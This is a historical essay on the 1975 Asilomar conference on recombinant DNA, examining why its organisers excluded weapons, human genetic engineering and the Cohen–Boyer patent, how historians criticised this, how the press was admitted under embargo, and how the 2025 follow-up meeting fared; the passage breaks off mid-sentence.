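# What the 1975 Asilomar Meeting Left Off Its Agenda, Whom It Let Watch, and What That Suggests for AI Meetings

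## The 1975 meeting and the organisers' reasons for a narrow agenda

The International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules took place on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, came to decide whether and how to resume certain experiments that their field had voluntarily paused seven months earlier. They ended the pause and agreed on safety rules, and people have used "Asilomar" ever since as shorthand for scientists regulating their own work. The organisers limited the agenda to the safety of laboratory research. On the first morning, one of them told the audience that they would not discuss biological warfare or the genetic engineering of human beings.

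### Recombinant DNA and the moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make in the laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 they could do this in a few steps. They cut the DNA with restriction enzymes, which bacteria make as a defence against foreign DNA and which cut at particular sites. One of these enzymes, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it has cut will attach to each other. Researchers used this to splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. They then put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which copied the gene as it multiplied.

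The alarm arose because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, wanted to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a virologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that if the virus could cause cancer in people, the bacterium might spread it. Berg was indignant, then consulted colleagues and put the experiment off. Nobody had evidence of a hazard, but *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) explains that most of those doing the work had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and had never learned the precautions that microbiologists take for granted. Meanwhile the technique got easier. In *Science,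 Interrupted* (2025), a Science History Institute podcast that draws on the conference tapes, Mertz says the procedure had gone from six enzymes to two, which put it within reach of a bright high school student.

The worry became public in 1973. That June, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described how two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, had been joined into one. Those still present on the last morning voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the letter. They warned that some hybrid molecules might "prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", but admitted that nobody had yet established any hazard. The letter's text is in the slides for *Asilomar* (Baltimore, 2017), a talk by David Baltimore, the MIT virologist who later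 helped organise the 1975 meeting.

The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its answer in July 1974. The committee called for a moratorium in which scientists everywhere would defer two types of experiment. One was making plasmids that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins. The other was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also urged caution with other animal DNA, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

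The limits of the 1975 agenda were already present in that proposal. Berg's committee wanted a meeting of "involved scientists" who would review progress and discuss "appropriate ways to deal with the potential biohazards". *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, later gave the same purpose in nearly the same words. The membership of the 1974 panel also suggested a narrow focus. Richard Roblin, another member, had suggested Leon Kass and Jonathan Beckwith, who both cared chiefly about the social uses of science, but neither joined. According to Sheldon Krimsky's 1982 history of the controversy, Berg was thinking only about biohazards at the time. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, quotes Krimsky's account at length.

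### Who came, and what they discussed

Berg took suggestions for invitations but decided the final list. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and later worked through the tapes and archives, gives the fullest account of it in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He counts about 90 Americans and another 60 people from 12 countries, including five Soviet scientists. On the tapes, Baltimore gives slightly lower figures of 86 American and 53 foreign scientists, and Fredrickson's own appendix also lists 53 foreign participants. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) puts the foreign share lower still, at almost a third.

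Nobody came as the delegate of an organisation, but the list includes people from Merck, General Electric and the drug company G.D. Searle, officials from the NIH and the National Science Foundation, and one scientist each from Los Alamos and the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. Four lawyers and sixteen journalists made up most of the rest. The selection was narrow even for a meeting about laboratory safety. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a British reference laboratory for gut infections, complained afterwards that only a handful of those present had experience with dangerous germs. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute regretted the absence of ecologists.

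The printed programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), mostly lists technical talks on the ecology of gut bacteria, the biology of plasmids and the behaviour of tumour viruses. Three working groups, on plasmids, animal viruses and DNA from higher organisms, each had a session to propose guidelines. The common idea was containment, which means keeping altered organisms from escaping, and riskier-looking experiments would need more of it. Containment could be physical, relying on equipment and laboratory practice, or biological, relying on bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge promoted biological containment on the Tuesday.

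The timetable was tight. The animal virus group arrived on Sunday night unaware that its report was already due, and wrote one after dinner. The organisers left only Thursday morning, from 8:30 to noon, for discussing and adopting a statement.

### What Baltimore ruled out

Baltimore opened the meeting and set its boundaries in his remarks. According to the most detailed account, a paraphrase by Krimsky that Grace reproduces, he excluded two subjects. The first was the use of recombinant DNA for genetic engineering, which he called "replete with values and political motivations" and likely to obscure the technical discussion of biohazards. The second was the use of gene splicing for military weapons.

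Later accounts do not quite agree with this list or with one another. On his 2017 slides, Baltimore lists "human gene alteration" and biological warfare as the questions left for the future. This fits Krimsky's account and makes clear that "genetic engineering" there meant altering people. In a 2015 interview with Grace, Berg remembered the two subjects as germ warfare and "ethics with a capital E". Matthew Cobb, a zoologist who has written a history of genetic engineering, told the Science History Institute that there were three subjects: medical applications, commercial applications and biological weapons.

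Biological warfare is on every list. Human genetic engineering, including what we now call gene therapy, is on the two lists closest to Baltimore's own words, and "wider ethics" seems to be Berg's later label for the same exclusion. The commercial item is doubtful. If Baltimore did exclude commerce, he can only have meant its economics, because industrial production came up as a safety matter. The working group on higher organisms considered factories growing bacteria to make insulin, and recommended that nobody do this until the bacteria had proved harmless even if they escaped.

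The plasmid group also raised the subject of weapons, which the meeting would not discuss, in a report that participants had before them. The group wrote that "perhaps the greatest potential for biohazards" lay in military applications, and urged an international treaty banning the construction of altered microbes for any military purpose.

### The reasons, then and later

The organisers left these subjects out deliberately, and at least two of the five already had an interest in them. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, Berg stayed up until midnight debating the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering with some eighty colleagues, as Cassata and de Chadarevian relate. Roblin had published an essay in *Science* on human gene therapy. Baltimore had worried about the military use of biology before recombinant DNA existed.

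The organisers have defended the decision many times since, and two of their reasons date from 1975. In his opening remarks, Baltimore argued that questions of value would cloud the technical ones. On 22 May 1975, he wrote on behalf of the American organisers to Fred Iklé at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explaining that the meeting had not discussed biological warfare because the organisers were "more concerned about the potential public health consequences of current research" (Baltimore, 1975).

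The organisers gave their other reasons later, at least in the statements that Grace collects. In 1978 Singer argued that it was premature to make policy for distant applications. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that the choice of agenda was "due neither to oversight nor unawareness; it was deliberate", because there was too little time at Asilomar and the applications were speculative. Berg repeated the point in 2004, adding that the organisers had expected others to deal with the remaining issues "as they became imminent and estimable". In the 2015 interviews, Berg and Baltimore also cited a lack of competence. Berg said the scientists felt they had no control over germ warfare and little useful to say about it, and Baltimore said they felt unqualified to answer moral questions on behalf of everyone else.

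Baltimore's letter to Iklé makes it hard to accept another reason often credited to the organisers, that the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, already covered the matter. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) calls this their "pretense" for ruling the subject out. Baltimore wrote that "now that the Asilomar Conference is behind us" the organisers had become concerned about whether existing treaties covered the new techniques, and he asked whether the Convention was relevant. He thought it probably was, since its first article bans biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production". Someone may have taken this for granted in February, and Baltimore may only have been checking. But he gave Iklé a different reason for leaving the subject out,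 and the plasmid group would hardly have called for a new ban if everyone had believed that the old one was enough.

A reason given late can still be true. The programme clearly shows that time was short. The claim that the applications were remote is fair for gene therapy but weaker for weapons, since Berg told Grace that scientists could already foresee people making "extremely nasty organisms". The organisers' claim that they lacked the competence to discuss weapons is weaker still as an account of what they thought in 1975. Asking for a treaty, or asking an official what a treaty means, takes no expertise in weapons, and biologists did both within three months.

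The best defence of the organisers is the position they were in. They had persuaded researchers around the world to stop work, and those researchers were waiting for an answer. Baltimore told the participants that if they left divided "there is no one else to appeal to". The scientists at the meeting could barely estimate whether a weakened gut bacterium was dangerous, which was a question within their own field. Adding the future of human heredity and the secret programmes of the Cold War would have required them to settle, in the same three and a half days, matters on which they had neither data nor authority and would probably disagree. Failure would have left either an indefinite halt or no rules. Even Krimsky, who lists the boundaries of discussion among the meeting's severe limitations, conceded that opening up the process risked losing control of the issues. One of the four non-scientists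 present recalls, in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that a reunion 25 years later concluded that the meeting had succeeded only because the organisers narrowed the questions to safety. Many leaders of the original meeting took part in that reunion, so they were partly judging their own work, though historians and ethicists also attended.

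### The lawyers' evening and the vote

The agenda included legal and ethical questions as well as technical ones. On Monday after lunch, Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, told the scientists that government would ultimately decide public policy on their research. On Wednesday evening, Daniel Singer, a lawyer and vice president of the Hastings Institute, a bioethics centre, chaired a session on responsibility and how to balance risks and benefits. According to the programme, it would "touch on ethical issues insofar as responsibility is concerned". Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the audience that some regulation was necessary and that the public would insist on a say. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, covered negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and remarked in passing that the secretary of labor might have final authority over the rules for the scientists'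 experiments.

The risk of liability affected the scientists most. Berg told Grace that some of them "blanched", and that the session changed the outcome of the meeting quite dramatically, because people who had been inclined to carry on as before now saw that they had to recommend something. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Capron recalls much the same message, that if the scientists did not take the lead in being careful, less well-informed people would step in. Baltimore had already described the coming meeting to an audience at MIT in 1974 as a way of "avoiding governmental responses", according to an article that the campaign site GMWatch reposted. The historian Susan Wright, whom Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* quotes, considers the exclusions essential to a plan for voluntary controls. Law entered the discussion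 mainly as a threat to researchers and a reason to write rules quickly, and nobody used the evening to ask what the technology should be for.

The organising committee stayed up that night drafting a statement, which participants received on Thursday morning. Berg did not want ballots; by one recollection in Grace's notes, the drafters expected to lose a vote. Brenner asked for a show of hands anyway, on a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Support was overwhelming. Order began to break down when the discussion turned to which experiments needed which level of containment. One man shouted that the committee had "prostituted" his working group's report. With the lunch bell ringing, Berg asked who was in favour of the document as a provisional statement. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, protested that he could not support something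 whose wording he had not seen. Fredrickson reports that about four people voted against it, including Cohen, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg. Kourilsky, who also voted no, remembered four or five.

The events of that morning only partly support the organisers' case for a narrow agenda. Scientists who shared a field and a strong wish to get back to work nearly ran out of time on containment levels alone, which suggests that a wider agenda would have made them miss their deadline. But the committee had badly underestimated its support, and given the final margin, an hour on weapons might not have stopped the statement from passing.

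On 28 February, the day after the meeting closed, the NIH's new advisory committee on recombinant DNA met for the first time. Fredrickson records that it adopted the meeting's provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded American laboratories. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts that the NIH's director issued formal rules embodying many of the same principles in June 1976, and that the agency relaxed them over the following years as the feared dangers failed to appear.

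## Historians' objections to leaving out weapons, ethics and money

The organisers defended the narrow agenda as the only way to reach a decision in three and a half days. Susan Wright argues that this agenda also settled who would govern the technology. She bases her argument on some twenty years of interviews and archive work, which went into *Molecular Politics* (1994), her history of how the United States and Britain introduced controls on genetic engineering and then dismantled most of them.

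### How a safety question made biologists the judges

Wright starts from the fact that nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were. The uncertainty lasted throughout the decade she studied, 1972 to 1982, so science alone could not determine the policy and somebody had to choose one. Only biologists were qualified to judge whether a weakened gut bacterium could survive outside a laboratory, but they had no more standing than anyone else to decide whether armies should have the technique or who should profit from it. By treating recombinant DNA as a problem of laboratory safety, the organisers made the people at the meeting the natural judges. It then seemed obvious that biomedical researchers should write the rules and that the NIH, which funded them, should run the system.

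Wright thinks the organisers intended this outcome from the start. In the email that Biosafety Now published in 2025, she describes the meeting as "an inherently political event", designed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. For that purpose, she says, it was "essential" for Berg's committee to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public settled the dispute by pressing their interests, without resolving the technical problems. She draws on critics of mainstream political science such as Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who held that people exercise power partly by keeping questions from coming up for decision.

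The dates support her about the earlier decision. In 1974 Berg's group had asked the NIH for an advisory committee to devise guidelines, so by February 1975 it was clear where any recommendations would go. Roger Dworkin, one of the lawyers who spoke on the Wednesday evening, describes the mood in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978). He recalls that those running the sessions ignored questions about public policy or ruled them out of order, except that speakers repeatedly made the point that avoiding outside control was crucial.

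The word "essential" is a stronger claim than this, because it concerns the organisers' motives. Organisers who worried only about running out of time would have drawn up much the same agenda. But Wright's point about the effect holds whatever the organisers intended. The NIH could handle an agenda of laboratory hazards alone. It could attach conditions to its grants, but it had no authority over armies and little over private companies.

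Wright's comparison with Britain comes close to testing her argument. The British put trade union representatives of laboratory workers on their Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which oversaw this research, and the Americans had nothing similar. From 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy, as one would expect if the choice of judges matters. After 1978, worries about international competition overcame the unions' reservations, and the two countries' policies converged again.

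### Means and ends

The historian Charles Weiner was interviewing participants for MIT's archives within months of the meeting. In a passage that GMWatch quotes, he complains that the organisers excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and concentrated "on the means, not the ends".

The lawyers' evening gave ethics a formal place, and Berg and colleagues count it among the programme's five subjects. But the lawyers, unlike the scientific panels, prepared no working papers, and Dworkin remembers that scientists outnumbered policy experts by about thirty-five to one. To his knowledge, the people drafting the final statement never asked the lawyers for help. He thought the scientists treated ethics with "tolerant disregard". He also noticed that nobody raised the possibility of not doing the research at all. He concluded that by 1975 the technique already existed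 and had excited too many people for that question to mean anything.

The organisers could reply that one meeting cannot do everything and that others should consider the purposes of the research. The French government did divide the work. According to Fredrickson, its research agency responded to the 1974 moratorium by setting up two committees, one for ethical problems and one that later set safety limits using the Asilomar guidelines. The ethics committee was not a cross-section of the public, since a physician chaired it and its members included the biologists Jacques Monod and François Jacob, but it was at least assigned the subject. Berg's committee, by contrast, did not ask anyone to consider ethics or weapons in its four recommendations of 1974. This makes it harder to accept the organisers' later explanation that they had expected others to deal with those subjects.

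Sheldon Krimsky's objections are more about procedure. As Fredrickson summarises them, Krimsky criticised the choice of participants, the unclear way of reaching decisions, the boundaries of discussion, the lack of public participation and the control of dissent. He suggested that the organisers could have taken nominations from health organisations, invited papers openly, and consulted environmental and workplace safety groups. These proposals would mostly have brought more kinds of expertise to the same question about hazards. Krimsky admitted that widening the process in these ways risked losing control of the issues. This admission helps the organisers less than it first appears to, because the risk came from inviting more people, which a session on weapons would not have required.

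The most sweeping criticism comes from Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science. His *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that the meeting's lasting influence has little to do with its rules and comes from its model of scientists governing themselves, which may win public acquiescence for a while but has ended in "reactive distrust". He had made a related argument with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that scientists begin by narrowing the questions to "the risks that scientists know best" and so shape which forms of governance a society may consider. That argument is close to Wright's and rests on the same evidence. The claim about distrust is harder to support, because public suspicion of biotechnology has many sources, including the conduct of companies that had no part in the meeting, and nobody can observe how much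 there would have been if the organisers had chosen a broader agenda.

### The Soviet delegates

Matthew Cobb's account of the Soviet delegates makes the exclusion of weapons look worse. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and according to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the "affable" Soviet delegates at Asilomar were involved in it. That essay gives no names, dates or documents. Cobb had made the case earlier, in a February 2025 article in *Nature*. According to South Seattle Emerald's summary of that article, Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to create weapons in return for large increases in funding for their laboratories, and three of them came to Asilomar, hid the connection and played along with the belief that Soviet science was far behind.

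The number does not match Fredrickson's list of participants, which has five, from two Moscow institutes. Perhaps only three of the five had links to the programme, or the newspaper miscounted. "Involved" could also mean anything from designing weapons to working at an institute that took military money. Other details fit Cobb's account without proving it. A. A. Bayev, who spoke for the delegation at the close, said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. He left Fredrickson with the "wistful impression" that molecular biology was lagging in the Soviet Union. If this was an act, it was a plausible one, because Soviet genetics had suffered badly under Stalin.

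The Soviet biological weapons programme certainly existed. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of a book on the subject, describes how Soviet scientists spent years trying to make a virus that combined genetic material from two or more organisms. The plasmid working group had worried about this military use when it called for a treaty.

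That worry disappeared from the published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), which contains nothing about weapons or military use. The Emerald mentions a weak reference to biological warfare in a statement that accompanied the declaration. That statement may be the plasmid group's report, since the organisers appended the working papers to their own report.

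The published statement does cover some experiments that a weapons designer would want. It defers cloning toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous germs, on the ground that existing laboratories and host bacteria could not contain them. The plasmid group seems to have wanted a firmer rule. An apparent copy of its report, on the anonymous website *stanley norman cohen b1935*, puts some experiments, such as inserting the genes for botulinum toxin into *E. coli*, in a top class that nobody should do for the present "regardless of containment conditions". The change matters for weapons because a military laboratory can answer an objection based only on poor containment by building better containment.

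A debate at Asilomar would almost certainly not have changed Soviet policy. The Soviet government had signed the Biological Weapons Convention and was preparing to break it in secret. The Convention came into force only in March 1975, a month after the meeting, and it has no inspection system. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans only the use of such weapons in war. A resolution by 150 biologists would have been weaker than either treaty. Dworkin argued in 1978, long before the Soviet programme became public, that governments are the most likely abusers of science and that a meeting of experts is unlikely to restrain them.

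A debate about weapons might still have led Western biologists to ask earlier whether a treaty without inspections was enough, and it would have obliged the Soviet delegates to say something in public about military work. But Moscow might have kept its scientists at home if weapons had been on the programme, and Dworkin valued having foreign scientists there because it made other countries more likely to proceed slowly too. Cobb's discovery shows that the organisers left out a very important subject, but not that including it would have made anyone safer.

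### The patent

The silence about money is harder to defend. In November 1974, three months before the meeting, Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques of recombinant DNA, drawing on work by Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. The University of California, where Boyer worked, shared in it. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg and his graduate student John Morrow knew of the plan before the meeting. Cobb writes that Berg found out a few weeks beforehand and was horrified. Berg was not named as an inventor, but according to the Emerald he decided to let the participants work without knowing about the application. The patent office granted the patent in 1980. According to the Emerald, it earned the two universities and the two inventors about $255 million.

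Both inventors attended the meeting, and Cohen sat on the plasmid group that classified the hazards. Nothing suggests that this made the group lenient. Fredrickson calls its conclusions "most conservative", and Cohen voted against the final statement. But the participants lacked information relevant to what they were agreeing to. In the published statement they promised to make safer bacteria and plasmids "freely available to all interested investigators", while two universities were trying to patent the method for using them.

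The organisers' reasons for leaving out other subjects do not explain why they left out the patent application. They called the technology's uses speculative, but the patent application was already on file. They said they lacked time and expertise, but Berg could have disclosed the application in a sentence. The commercial promise was not a surprise either. Yi traces it to a 1969 thesis proposal by Peter Lobban, another Stanford student, who suggested using bacteria to mass-produce human hormones. Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976 to pursue the idea.

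There was a strong practical reason for silence. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick, and the Emerald's column suggests that the news would probably have wrecked the meeting. But if it could have done that, the participants surely had a claim to know it. Dworkin, who was thinking more of scientific glory than of money, argued that scientists who regulate themselves will always face a charge of self-interest, which does damage even when it is false. In this case the charge was partly true. Stanford later defended the patent as a way to enforce safety rules, but Yi finds little sign that this worked, and points out that the team racing to clone insulin at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that came out of the meeting.

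While the applications were still pending, *Dealing With Experts*, by the activist scientists' group Science for the People, cited them alongside the briefings that molecular biologists were giving on Wall Street.

### A broad agenda in 2025

The organisers' other main defence is that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement. A meeting fifty years later seems to bear them out. In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos, the bioengineer Drew Endy and the Science History Institute brought 300 people to Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". They designed it partly as an answer to criticisms of 1975. According to Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the participants included regulators, social scientists, entrepreneurs, artists and sixty young researchers. There were five themes:

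- pathogen research and biological weapons
- artificial intelligence and biotechnology
- synthetic cells
- the use of engineered organisms outside conventional containment
- the future of biotechnology more generally, including who takes part in decisions about it

The meeting reached no joint conclusion. Cobb, who took part, says it soon became clear that participants could not produce even one position paper for each theme. Instead, they drafted nearly thirty statements and discussed them online for weeks. A statement needed the backing of 10 per cent of participants, about thirty people, to be made public, and 27 met that threshold. The organisers called them "entreaties" so that people could sign without agreeing with every word. Two, on the use of biotechnology in conservation, mainly set out the arguments on each side. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had also attended the 1975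 meeting, told *Science* that he was "a bit disappointed" not to see a clear agenda.

Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) uses the philosophy of language to contrast the 1975 meeting's promise with the 2025 meeting's entreaty. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into rules. People who sign an entreaty ask others to act without committing themselves to anything, so a regulator has no commitment to turn into rules.

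Yet weapons, the subject that the 1975 organisers thought too difficult, was one of the easiest in 2025. Biosafety Now quotes *Science*'s report that participants broadly agreed on red lines around biological weapons and "mirror life", meaning bacteria built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. They could not agree about artificial intelligence, synthetic cells or research on dangerous pathogens. Condemning weapons in general is easier than deciding which experiments come too close to making one, and the open agenda did little to help with that harder question. Cobb reports that the organisers had specifically raised "gain of function" research, in which virologists study how dangerous natural viruses might become, but participants hardly discussed whether it should go on. They also did not debate the genetic engineering of human embryos.

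This is weak evidence about what would have happened in 1975, because so much else had changed. The 1975 participants had a moratorium to lift, a deadline and a fear of harsher rules from Washington. In 2025 nobody was waiting to restart an experiment, and the political threat was cuts to research budgets. Michael Imperiale, a virologist interviewed by Connecticut Public (2025), points out that only a "very tiny number" of people did this work in 1975, whereas the tools are now cheap and widely available. The 2025 organisers also widened the guest list and the agenda at the same time, so nobody can tell which change made agreement harder.

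The 2025 meeting also had a far broader agenda than critics of the 1975 meeting needed to make their case. Its outcome suggests that 300 people with five large themes and no deadline will struggle to produce one document. It provides very little evidence about whether one session on weapons, or one sentence about a patent, would have prevented agreement among 150 molecular biologists who badly wanted to return to work.

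## Sixteen journalists under an embargo

The organisers were stricter about what participants could discuss than about who could watch. They invited sixteen journalists to attend the whole meeting, on condition that nobody filed a story until it ended. Fredrickson lists them by name. Seven worked for large American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and six for scientific or medical publications, including *Science* and *Nature*. The other three came from the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation and *Rolling Stone*. The list includes nobody from the Associated Press or United Press International, the agencies that supplied many local American papers with national news.

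### The terms of access

The participants settled the rule about tape recorders on the opening day. In September 1974 the organisers had decided to tape the sessions for an archive but not to publish proceedings, because of the work involved. Any speaker could ask them to stop the tape, and nobody did. When the scientists noticed the "small forest of microphones" that the journalists had set up, they discussed it and agreed that reporters could use their recordings to prepare stories but not broadcast any part of them. The embargo ended with the meeting, and a press conference followed the next day.

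Berg had run an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists came, and the organisers made no effort to invite the press. But they published the proceedings, including remarks from the floor. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for controlling cancer. James Watson replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily, since the victims might have no connection with the research. In 1975 the organisers admitted reporters but published no proceedings. Until historians got to the archive, outsiders depended largely on the journalists to learn what the scientists had said to one another.

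It is unclear whether the organisers offered this access or gave in to pressure for it. Fredrickson does not say, and refers readers to pages 115–118 of John Lear's *Recombinant DNA: The Untold Story* (1978). The account by Lear, a former science editor of *Saturday Review*, needs some checking. Kirkus Reviews (1978) called his stance polemical, and Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Lear gave Francis Crick a knighthood he never had. Stevens and Newman (2025), in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, mention critics' anger at the lack of public participation, then say that the meeting "eventually" admitted some of the press. This hints at a concession, but they cite no evidence for it, and they are long-standing critics of the biotechnology industry. The embargo fits either version, since the organisers would have had reason to ask for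 a delay whether they wanted publicity or only tolerated it. The rule about recorders looks more like a concession, because the scientists agreed to it only after the microphones were in place.

The delay was useful because it gave the journalists several days to learn a difficult subject before they had to explain it. The organisers had already seen haste cause confusion. When Berg's committee called for the moratorium, as Peterson recounts, newspapers ran headlines such as "Scientists urge ban on Genetic Research". A transmission error also dropped some words from the version in *Nature*, so British researchers thought the committee wanted them to stop work on naturally occurring plasmids as well.

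The embargo also let scientists change their minds before anyone printed their first opinions. On the Tuesday, the animal virus group proposed handling most experiments under existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, wrote a dissenting report asking for safer viruses and plasmids first. A day later the group unanimously revised its proposal to endorse biological as well as physical containment for experiments that put viral or animal DNA into bacteria. The members might have found this harder if that morning's newspapers had reported their split.

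### What Michael Rogers preserved

The official statement records what the participants agreed but very little of how they reached agreement. Michael Rogers of *Rolling Stone* recorded much of the rest in articles he collected in 1977 as *Biohazard*. According to Rogers, when the plasmid group presented its long and strict report on the Tuesday, Joshua Lederberg said he was worried about its recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Ephraim Anderson asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had handled germs capable of causing epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had probably all had too little experience, and Anderson then criticised their grammar. Watson, who had signed the call for the moratorium, now wanted it to end without the kind of restrictions the group was proposing. Maxine Singer immediately stood up and asked him what had changed in six months.

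Fredrickson had access to the original tapes but still relied on Rogers for these exchanges. The exchanges are useful evidence about motives that the published statement does not reveal. Lederberg was objecting to the report's legal consequences, whatever he thought of the hazards, and Singer evidently doubted that Watson had learned anything new about the risks.

Rogers is also Cobb's source for an episode that bears on the Soviet delegation. Alexander Goldfarb, a molecular biologist trying to leave the Soviet Union, appealed to the meeting for support, and it ignored him.

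Rogers's independence had limits. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977), an unsigned review of *Biohazard*, objects that he rarely looks beyond the scientists' view of the problem, caricatures their critics, and leaves the ethics of the decision-making to the last chapter. The reviewer plainly sided with the critics. But if the description is fair, even the reporter most independent of the scientists wrote mostly about the subject they had chosen.

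### The letter from Science for the People

The journalists could watch the meeting but had no say in it, and the scientists who tried to influence it from outside had little success. On the Wednesday morning, participants received an open letter from the genetic engineering group of Science for the People. Its nine signers were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists from Harvard, MIT and Boston University, so they knew the science. They wrote that decisions about this research "must not be made without public participation", and that they did not believe molecular biologists could regulate it wisely on their own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until several proposals for involving the public had taken effect. Fredrickson reports that the participants did not formally discuss the letter and that scientific talks filled the morning.

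The organisers had invited one of the signers, Jonathan Beckwith, whose team at Harvard had been the first to isolate a gene, but he was unable to come. According to Peterson, Beckwith suggested a postdoctoral researcher from Science for the People instead, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists, not representatives of particular organisations. Berg and Baltimore believed they had also invited Jonathan King of MIT, another signer, but King said they had not. The organisers were evidently willing to have critics attend as individual scientists, provided they were senior.

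The letter's signers would probably have lost a debate on it, since most participants wanted the moratorium to end. The debate would also have taken time from a crowded programme. But the organisers would have had to explain, in front of sixteen reporters, why they thought it right to decide without the public.

### How the press framed the story

Fredrickson describes the coverage as "generally laudatory, respectful". Rae Goodell, who taught science writing at MIT, took a similar view in Columbia Journalism Review (1980). She thought that the science writers at Asilomar had produced very fine accounts, but that most of their stories were rather alike and assumed that the safety problem was in good hands. She named Rogers's report as an exception. She argued that scientists in the wider controversy tended to reduce the issue to immediate health risks, and that press coverage narrowed in the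 same way. Goodell worked from named examples and did not count stories, so her article cannot show how common the pattern was.

She also says that the press generally waited for others, beginning with Senator Edward Kennedy, to object to scientists regulating themselves. This is a little generous to the reporters at Asilomar, because they were still there when the Science for the People letter made that objection.

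Some journalists did take up the ethics of genetic engineering later in 1975. Goodell cites articles by Albert Rosenfeld in *Saturday Review* that July and Victor McElheny in the *New York Times* in December. She credits a series of academic conferences on ethics with helping to prompt them, which suggests that reporters wrote about whatever the latest meeting had discussed. The subject was hardly new to them. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, finds that the idea of genetic engineering was already widespread in the media in the early 1970s. In May 1973, *Medical World News* had published a long article on human genetic engineering, promising "No Brave New World but Brand New Medical Potentials".

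Goodell attributes the narrow coverage to how science writers worked, not to the embargo. She cites research by the journalism professor Sharon Dunwoody, who found that leading science writers formed an "inner club" whose members shared information and followed one another's leads. Goodell adds that they relied on a similar circle of eminent scientists for story ideas and judgements about what was sound. McElheny, who covered Asilomar for the *New York Times*, fits this description. In an interview clip, DNA Learning Center's *Why Asilomar conference was a bad idea, Victor McElheny*, he says that he reported on science partly out of devotion to it as "the only rational raft", and that he had expected the call for a moratorium to bring "ill-informed political and public interference". He was speaking with hindsight, and more about the 1974 letter than the meeting, but he shared the organisers'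 fear of outside control.

Pfund and Hofstadter (1981), at Stanford's medical school, studied how the press covered the industrial development of gene splicing. According to Goodell, who summarises their findings without giving the sample size, reporters had regularly quoted environmentalists and scientists critical of the research, but by the end of 1977 such quotations were "the exception rather than the rule". Company spokesmen later replaced university researchers and leading lobbyists as the main sources, and reporters seldom balanced their views with those of labour or experts on workplace hazards. The Asilomar embargo had ended years earlier, so reporters did not need one to adopt their sources' point of view.

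Goodell's examples also provide some evidence in favour of having admitted the press. Several of the journalists she singles out for more sceptical work had been at Asilomar:

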